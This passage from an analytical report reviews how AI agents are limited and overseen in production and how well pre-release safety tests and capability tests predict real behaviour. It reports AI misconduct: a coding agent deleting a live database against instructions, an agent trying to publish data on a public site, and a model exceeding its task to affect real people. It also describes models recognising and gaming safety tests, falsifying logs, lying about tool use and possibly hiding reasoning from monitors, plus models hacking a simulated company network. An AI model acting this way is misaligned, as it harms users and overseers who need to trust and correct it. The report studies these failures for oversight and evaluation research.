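The study also can't show that short runs or human checks made these agents succeed, because it has no comparison group of abandoned projects, which may have had the same features. When Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research systems, agents took more steps without human involvement. That may be because teams tighten the limits before launch, or because agents with loose limits are the ones that never launch.

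### What each restriction buys, and what it costs

**Limiting agents to fewer steps** helps because uncorrected errors compound over a long task. If an agent stops after every ten steps, a person can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. However, someone would have to step in at least nine times during a 100-step task, which may cost more than the agent saves. A fixed workflow helps in a similar way. The insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and it works autonomously only within each stage. This makes it less flexible, because a person has to handle any case that needs the stages in another order.

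**Human approval.** Six of the interviewed teams let their agents read data but not change anything. The fault-finding agent, for example, writes a report and proposes a repair, which an engineer carries out. This prevents the agent from causing damage directly, but a mistaken diagnosis can still mislead the engineer. The organisation also saves only the time spent on diagnosis.

Approval also protects an organisation only if the person pays attention. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests for approval. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and using both would have caught only six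 more.

The testers were working on somebody else's project, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic was also defending a decision to ask users for fewer approvals. Even so, real users approve 97% of such requests. But they reject 39% of the agent's plans, so users may scrutinise a few decisions about the direction of the work more closely than hundreds of decisions about single commands.

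For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. The developers aimed for "efficient, not perfect, oversight". Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which looks risky because maintainers often reject code that has passed its tests.

Some teams have a language model rate each output, and experts then review the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest. This saves a lot of time if the ratings are good, but agents and models often can't distinguish their failures from their successes on open-ended tasks.

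Organisations can test an agent with their own employees before giving it to customers. Employees can recognise a wrong answer and report it to the team responsible, and a mistake is less likely to lead to bad press or a lawsuit. But employees often know more than customers. A shop's staff know the returns policy and type complete order numbers, so a trial with them may overstate how well a refund agent will handle customers. It may also understate the agent's value, because staff already know many of the answers that would help a customer.

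Teams write instructions and checks to suit how a particular model behaves. When a new model formats an answer differently or calls tools in another order, the workflow can break, even if the model is better in general. One team in the study therefore ran old models alongside new ones. This preserves behaviour that the team has already tested, but engineers have to maintain two versions, and the agent misses out on improvements. Few teams train models on their own data because they would have to repeat the work after each upgrade.

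### Have the limits loosened in 2026?

Organisations have got AI agents to work in production for coding. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) tracked how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Among the longest 0.1% of runs, the time nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and then fell slightly. The median stayed at about 45 seconds. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval in about 20% of them, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving every step and instead intervened when something looked wrong.

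In August, Anthropic made an automated check the default for subscribers on several plans. The check reviews each of the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, and the agent goes back to asking for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had already turned off approvals at some point or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

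There is less evidence from other kinds of work. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. A Claude model made these judgements from partial information, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering. The figures come from one company and describe early 2026 at the latest, so they can't show whether banks or insurers have since relaxed a ten-step limit.

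### Three failures outside the test

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an application with it. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but that instruction was the only safeguard, because the agent still had permission to alter live data. In a benchmark, the same deletion would have meant one failed task, because testers use a copy of the database and restore it after each run. Replit responded by separating development databases from production databases. Several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already kept their agents in a separate copy of the system until other software had checked the changes.

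New York City's chatbot for business owners only gave advice, but some of that advice would have led people to break the law. Journalists at The Markup found in 2024 that it said, for example, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. A tester who knows the rule would spot the mistake, but a restaurant owner who asks because they don't know the rule can't tell that a confident answer is wrong. No expert checked the chatbot's answers before users saw them, whereas most of the customer-facing agents in Pan and colleagues' case studies support a specialist who makes the final check.

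The third case is a near miss at Anthropic. After Claude Code failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it before any data leaked. Such persistence raises scores on many benchmarks, because an agent that finds another way to do a task completes more of them. A test environment with no public site would have shown only a resourceful agent or a failed upload, not the risk of a leak.

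Better models might have avoided all three mistakes. But in the Replit and Anthropic cases, permissions or an automatic check could have stopped the damage whatever the model did. New York's problem was harder to fix, because the city would have needed either a more accurate system or a person to check the legal advice.

### Weak models or weak integration?

People who sell or study business AI offer two main explanations for failed pilots. Either the models are not good enough for the work, or organisations connect them badly to their software, data and staff.

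Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* that the ten-step limits in production reflect real gaps in models' abilities. They gave agents 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated seller of computer parts. GPT-5.2, the best model of December 2025, failed about 40% of them. Weaker models chose the wrong tools or put information in the wrong fields, while stronger ones more often missed something that a person would infer. For example, when asked which support tickets concerned returns, GPT-5 overlooked one from a parent who wanted a refund for a package that had already arrived.

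Those models are now a year old, and the researchers work for Surge AI, which made the simulation. One of their examples also fits the other explanation. A customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", but the database listed the name as "VortexLabs". Several models searched, found nothing and replied that the shop didn't stock them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more capable model, suspected a problem and solved the task by searching another way. A search tool that ignored spaces would also have solved it.

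Most business reports favour integration as the explanation. Challapally and colleagues describe a corporate lawyer whose firm had paid $50,000 for a contract-analysis tool. The lawyer preferred to draft with ChatGPT, although the vendor said its tool used the same underlying technology. If that was true, the model can't explain the lawyer's preference. Yet executives and users in the same report's survey ranked the quality of models' output as the second most common barrier, behind unwillingness to adopt new tools. That ranking is hard to reconcile with the report's claim that model quality is not what holds companies back.

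Cambridge Service Alliance (2026), working with the IT firm HCLTech, found that the organisations where AI had the largest effect on earnings had redesigned whole workflows. BCG's *From GenAI Ambition to Enterprise Value* uses evidence from more than 500 companies and attributes the difference between leaders and the rest to execution. IT firms and consultancies earn money from redesigning workflows, so they have reason to prefer this explanation. Successful companies may also be better managed in general, in which case the redesign would be partly a symptom of their success.

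Pan and colleagues' interviews support both explanations. Five of the 20 teams reported more errors as tasks became more complex, and five had trouble fitting the agent into older systems and their security rules. Seven lacked adequate tests for their own work and relied on experts while they built the tests. Without a way to measure an agent's errors, it is harder to tell which of the first two problems caused them.

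The trend over time also gives some support to the view that integration is the main obstacle. Models improved greatly between McKinsey's 2025 and 2026 surveys, but the share of organisations reporting any gain in earnings hardly changed. If weak models had been the main obstacle, that share should have begun to rise. It may still rise, since companies take time to replace old systems and earnings respond slowly. Anthropic also found that its longest coding runs grew steadily and didn't jump when it released new models, which suggests that users' trust and habits, as well as the models' ability, limited the agents.

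Integration is probably now a larger obstacle than model ability for routine work that current models can already do, such as sorting support tickets. Ability still matters more for long or unusual tasks and for those where nobody can check the answer. A company that kept records of a failed pilot can find out with little effort which was the larger obstacle. It can rerun the failed cases with a current model, changing nothing else, and then rerun them with the old model after correcting the tools and data.

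## Do safety tests before release predict how a model behaves after release?

A company that switches its agent to a new model relies partly on the developer's checks of how that model behaves. In 2025, OpenAI described two faults in ChatGPT that such checks can miss.

The first came with an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April and began to withdraw three days later. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it in a live comparison liked it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said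 the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

The live comparison failed because of what OpenAI measured: thumbs-up ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use. People often prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up ratings to the model's training in the same update, so the comparison probably shared the bias that had helped cause the problem. Unrealistic inputs can't explain the failure, because the requests came from real users.

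OpenAI described the other fault in August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*. ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation went on. For example, the model may correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages it may give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. A test with only short exchanges can't detect this, however many it includes. People who talk to a chatbot for hours may be among those who most need its safeguards.

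Both cases are examples of the evaluation gap described in the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues write that reliable safety testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after release. OpenAI's two cases have a simpler explanation, which is that the tests left something out. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o recognised its tests or cheated on them. Better coverage would help with such omissions, but not with a model that behaves well only because it recognises the test.

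### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. It matters most in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend, for example by admitting that it couldn't finish a task. The table gives three measures of evaluation awareness for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026).

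| Measure | How it works | Real ChatGPT conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A separate copy of the model reads the conversation and judges whether it was a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Stated awareness | A monitor searches the model's written reasoning for remarks that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test runs |
| Metagaming | A monitor searches the reasoning for thoughts about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

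The detector mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. A high detection rate shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but doesn't show that it did so while working on the task. Monitoring the model's written reasoning comes closer to measuring whether it did, but misses anything the model doesn't write down.

Anthropic also has an investigator review each test conversation using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge score the conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of conversations, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that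 Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) studied a stage of o3's reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. In alignment tests, the model's stated awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stage, before any safety training and without any practice on alignment tests. A likely reason is that a model scores better if it works out how a task will be graded. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the US level within a few months.

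If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 safety tests, its true rate of misbehavior in similar situations is probably below 0.3%, by the 3/n rule. But if it recognised 990 of them as tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one, only the other ten are evidence of how it will behave in real use, and ten clean results are compatible with a rate of misbehavior as high as 26%.

Even a large improvement in test results can be hard to interpret. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya used, an agent records readings above a permitted limit and has a reason to falsify the log. Between the end of the reinforcement learning stage and release, o3's rate of misaligned actions in this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and its rate of metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned either to act honestly or to leave its thoughts about graders out of its written reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya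 were still working on a way to tell the two apart.

The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to improved training or the models' awareness of the test.

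Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate considerably, and a true purpose had the opposite effect to a false one. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would follow in real work.

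An experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The share of runs with cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. Besides revealing that the task was a test, the line hinted at the test's purpose. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

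### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues, all at OpenAI, tried to avoid the problem by testing models on real conversations. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in an environment as close to production as the researchers can make it.
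3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers fix the instructions for an AI grader for each kind of misbehavior. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

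Suppose a user once asked ChatGPT for the cheapest train from Leeds to York. The researchers would remove the old model's answer and let the new model reply. If it claimed to have looked up the fares when it hadn't, the grader should count the reply as a lie about using tools.

The study covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. It used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. All were uncommon. The most frequent in GPT-5.4, presenting invented facts as true, occurred in about 322 of every 100,000 replies.

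GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. The rates of metagaming and stated awareness of being tested were also within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first used "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already uses these prompts in release decisions, but they were available for only nine of the harmful-content categories. The second method assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

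| Comparison | Deployment simulation | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction when a rate changed by at least 1.5 times, comparable categories | 92% | 54% (challenging prompts) |
| The same, all categories | 84% | Not available |
| Correct direction for changes of any size, comparable categories | 74% | 59% (challenging prompts) |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate, comparable categories | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 (challenging prompts) |
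| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate, all categories | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 (no change) |

The simulation's 92% and the challenging prompts' 54% represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, pooled over three changes of model, so the gap is only five cases. Three of those concerned extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to the challenging prompts on extremism, so the prompts could not predict a change in either direction. This is a real weakness of the prompts, because the rate of extremist content did change with each release. But it is limited evidence that the simulation is better for harmful content in general.

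OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be forecast as 15 or about 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, so almost any sensible guess would correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the study's figures imply a correlation of just under 0.9 for the simulation and about the same for assuming no change.

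The simulation was no better overall than assuming no change (p = 0.66), by the score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. It was closer for eight of the 11 categories in which GPT-5.4's rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine categories that changed less. Developers care most about large changes but can't know before release which categories will have them. The overall score also depends heavily on one category, invented facts, for which the simulation forecast 127 cases per 100,000 replies instead of 322. Without that category, the average would have slightly favored the simulation. The result is better read as inconclusive than as proof that the method adds nothing.

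The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it tripled to 35.2, which was 21 times the forecast.

The best evidence for the audit in step 3 comes from the same behavior, calculator hacking. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. They knew of no other significant new form of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the audit has succeeded only once, in hindsight, on a fairly common behavior.

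The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence somewhat. The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors that had both favored their method. Their method's advantage over challenging prompts in forecasting GPT-5.4's rates was not statistically significant with the original forecasts (p = 0.13) and was barely significant in the final analysis (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say that the final figure should not count as confirmation. Their openness makes the rest of the study more credible, but a release decision should not depend on one such forecast.

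### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people talk to the new model differently. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply in simulation to conversations that users had had with GPT-5.4 in production. The model and the conversations were the same as in production, so any difference in misbehavior had to come from the environment. They also compared these simulated replies with GPT-5.4's simulated replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's users, where any difference had to come from the change in conversations.

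The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect these errors arose mainly because they used different software from the system that serves ChatGPT's users, and they have since corrected the mismatch. If they are right, forecasts for later models should be noticeably better.

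The change in conversations mattered less, but these releases were only months apart. A model with substantially new abilities will attract requests that its predecessor's users never made, and replaying old conversations won't include them. For a typical category of misbehavior, the rate also varied more during one model's lifetime than between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues therefore think that the most recent conversations may give better forecasts, though OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions make this hard to confirm.

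The forecasts also cover only part of what people do with OpenAI's models. The main study left out business accounts, software that other companies build on the models (such as a shop's refund agent), the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Misbehavior may be more or less common in these cases.

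Agents are difficult to simulate because their actions change things outside the conversation. The researchers can't let an unreleased model loose on live systems to see whether it deletes a database, because the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict. Instead, they had another language model make up the responses of the agent's tools, and tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

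Another model couldn't tell the sessions apart, but this doesn't show that the simulation can forecast behavior accurately. The simulation did roughly reproduce GPT-5.4's known rates of misalignment, but forecasting how a new agent will behave with customers is harder.

The method might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. Sycophancy isn't one of the 20 categories, but it was common enough to appear in a large sample, and the audit could have found it if the auditing model classified flattery as misbehavior. Safeguards that weaken over a long conversation are harder to detect. The new model writes only one reply, after earlier replies by the old model, so the simulation could miss a decline that builds up through the new model's own replies. However, early trials that simulated several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

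### Can anyone outside OpenAI check?

OpenAI's staff developed deployment simulation, tested it on OpenAI's models and used an OpenAI model as the grader. The grader supplies both the forecast and the result, so the method predicts what the grader will flag. If the grader misses half of all invented facts both before and after release, the forecast will still look accurate. The grader also needs to read the model's reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, and a model that learned to hide its intentions would lower both the predicted and the measured rates.

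Outsiders can't repeat the main study because its conversations are private. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

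In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models. They found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Outside auditors can use such public data to roughly predict how a chatbot will behave, but the data is much less useful for predicting how agents will behave.

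Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of the WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that appeared in both sets of results, the ranking almost exactly matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. This could mean that ordinary conversations contain clues to how a model will behave when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty. The judge in their comparison was an OpenAI model, which may have favored OpenAI's models.

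### Rare and severe harms

Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a case. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had just one conversation a week, there would be 50 disasters a week. By the 3/n rule, a simulation of a million conversations that found no disasters would not rule out 1,500 a week.

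OpenAI says its experiments cannot practically measure behavior rarer than about one case in 200,000 messages. A larger sample would detect rarer behavior but take more computing time, and it would still represent ordinary users. It might not include anyone who rephrases a request for help with an attack hundreds of times until the model complies. An agent might also misbehave only in a situation that has not yet arisen, such as when it first gets permission to move large sums of money.

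Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for this. If such conversations make up 0.1% of traffic but half of the sample, each failure among them is given 1/500 of its usual weight in the final rate. This makes rare failures easier to find if the researchers know which conversations are risky and the old traffic contains some. For dangers that meet neither condition, developers need experts who try to provoke the failure and tests of what the model is capable of.

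### How strong is the case for low risk?

Developers have to judge the risk of severe harm without having measured how often it occurs. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings was low. The company had previously rated it "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows of should do little harm, and that its tests would probably have caught severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior. It also expects monitoring and other safeguards to prevent much of the harm if these claims are wrong. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness (models recognizing that they are being tested) may be more common than it believes.

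METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

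METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR's conclusions did not change before publication.

METR had much more access when it examined another part of the report, on the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers, so readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

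A claim of low risk can be correct even when tests of a model's behavior are weak. A shop can safely use a refund agent that may be dishonest if the agent cannot pay out more than £20. METR's agreement with Anthropic depends on roughly this kind of limit, except that the limit is the model's own ability, which rises with each release. The evidence therefore suggests that the models of July 2026 were probably low-risk, but gives much less reason to expect the same of their successors.

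## Do laboratory tests of dangerous abilities predict harm in the world?

METR's agreement that Anthropic's models were low-risk in July 2026 rested mainly on the limits of what those models could do. Such an argument needs good tests of dangerous abilities and an account of how the abilities tested could lead to harm. For a thief to steal customer records from the online shop using a language model, five things have to go right.

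| Link | What has to be true | How the theft can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model can do the task | It finds no way into the network |
| Elicitation | The person can get the model to do it | The model refuses, or the thief can't tell its good advice from its bad advice |
| Uplift | The model adds to the tools the person already had | Free hacking software would have worked just as well |
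| Obstacles | The person overcomes whatever the test left out | The shop's network is larger and messier than the test network |
| Defences | The people who could stop the harm fail to | An employee sees an alert and cuts the connection |

A high test score is usually evidence of only the first step from a dangerous ability to actual harm. Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they already had, so measuring it requires a comparison group.

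A break at any link prevents harm from that attempt, but attackers can try again. The thief needs only one success, like a vendor filming a demonstration. If each attempt has a 2% chance of getting through all five links, and attempts are independent, a thief who tries 100 shops has an 87% chance of robbing at least one. The price of an attempt therefore matters almost as much as its chance of success, because it limits how many times the thief can try.

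### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Models do very well on written biology tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to a post by a trial researcher for METR (2026).

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether novices could use such knowledge. They worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval: 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets that the experts had done. The models often did better alone than with a novice, much as they had in the Oxford trial, where members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The study therefore covers ability,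 elicitation and uplift, but it involved no physical laboratory work.

The research organisation Active Site ran the comparison in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group of 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Between June and August 2025, each participant worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stand in for parts of the work of building a virus. Participants received safety training but no instruction in methods, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

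The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. The table also gives what people had expected.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |

AI made no significant difference, but there were only nine completions in total, too few to rule out a large effect. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many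 as the trial had.

Other results suggest some benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but these results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. For these participants and AI models, AI probably gave a modest benefit and is unlikely to have given a very large one.

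The written tests had suggested far more uplift. The lower end of Zhang's interval, 2.63, is just above the upper end of this one. The two studies measured different things in different people, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much difference the laboratory makes. But a smaller uplift in the laboratory makes sense, because the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and a novice is unlikely to notice. People who used the models more were no more successful. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because a video shows what to do with one's hands.

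In some ways, the trial's participants had an easier job than an attacker would. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked participants to combine the tasks into one project. The models also ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The trial made other things harder. Participants couldn't ask a person for help or study at home, and they had only four hours of training in using AI. More importantly, they were novices. AI might help trained biologists more, because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, but this trial can't show how much.

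The models also dated from mid-2025. GPT-5 arrived in August, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the trial ended. All were at least six months old when the results came out in February 2026, and they are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that the best models could do. The result is good evidence that written scores overstated what novices could do in a laboratory in 2025, but it gives little reason to think that current models are safe.

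### Breaking into a simulated company

Tests of hacking can be more realistic, since the attack and its target are both software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has models try to break into them without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, a small, weakly defended network with a planted way in.

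AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder test. AISI spent five months building a network for a fictional company, Zero Energy, with help from a security company and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI followed many standard defensive practices and did not deliberately leave a way in. Three OpenAI models then tried to take control of Zero Energy's research systems.

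| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Some headlines gave a shorter time, including *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest of the 12 runs took five hours and 18 minutes. The article also gives the median, which was nearly three times as long.

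Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, which is still very high. But all 12 runs were against the same network, so they are weak evidence of how often the model would succeed against a different one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports results on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but in Irregular's tests it solved 39% of the challenges labeled hard and none of those labeled elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 17% of the hard ones. Both tests found a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but they give very different impressions of what the newer model can do.

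*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the limitations that AISI disclosed in Zero Energy. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. One Windows security feature was turned off because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which gave attackers fewer ways in but also less to navigate. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold.

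A company with an alert security team might have stopped these attacks early. A hundred failed attempts in a simulation only take up time, but on a monitored network they may lead defenders to cut off the access an intruder already has. Zero Energy doesn't show how often that would happen.

Other features of the test may have held the models back. They had no internet access and no human expert to steer them, and a larger budget or better supporting software might have improved their results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the result is "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' ability on this network, but the danger to real companies could be lower than the result suggests, because the test had no defenders, who could make an attack less likely to succeed.

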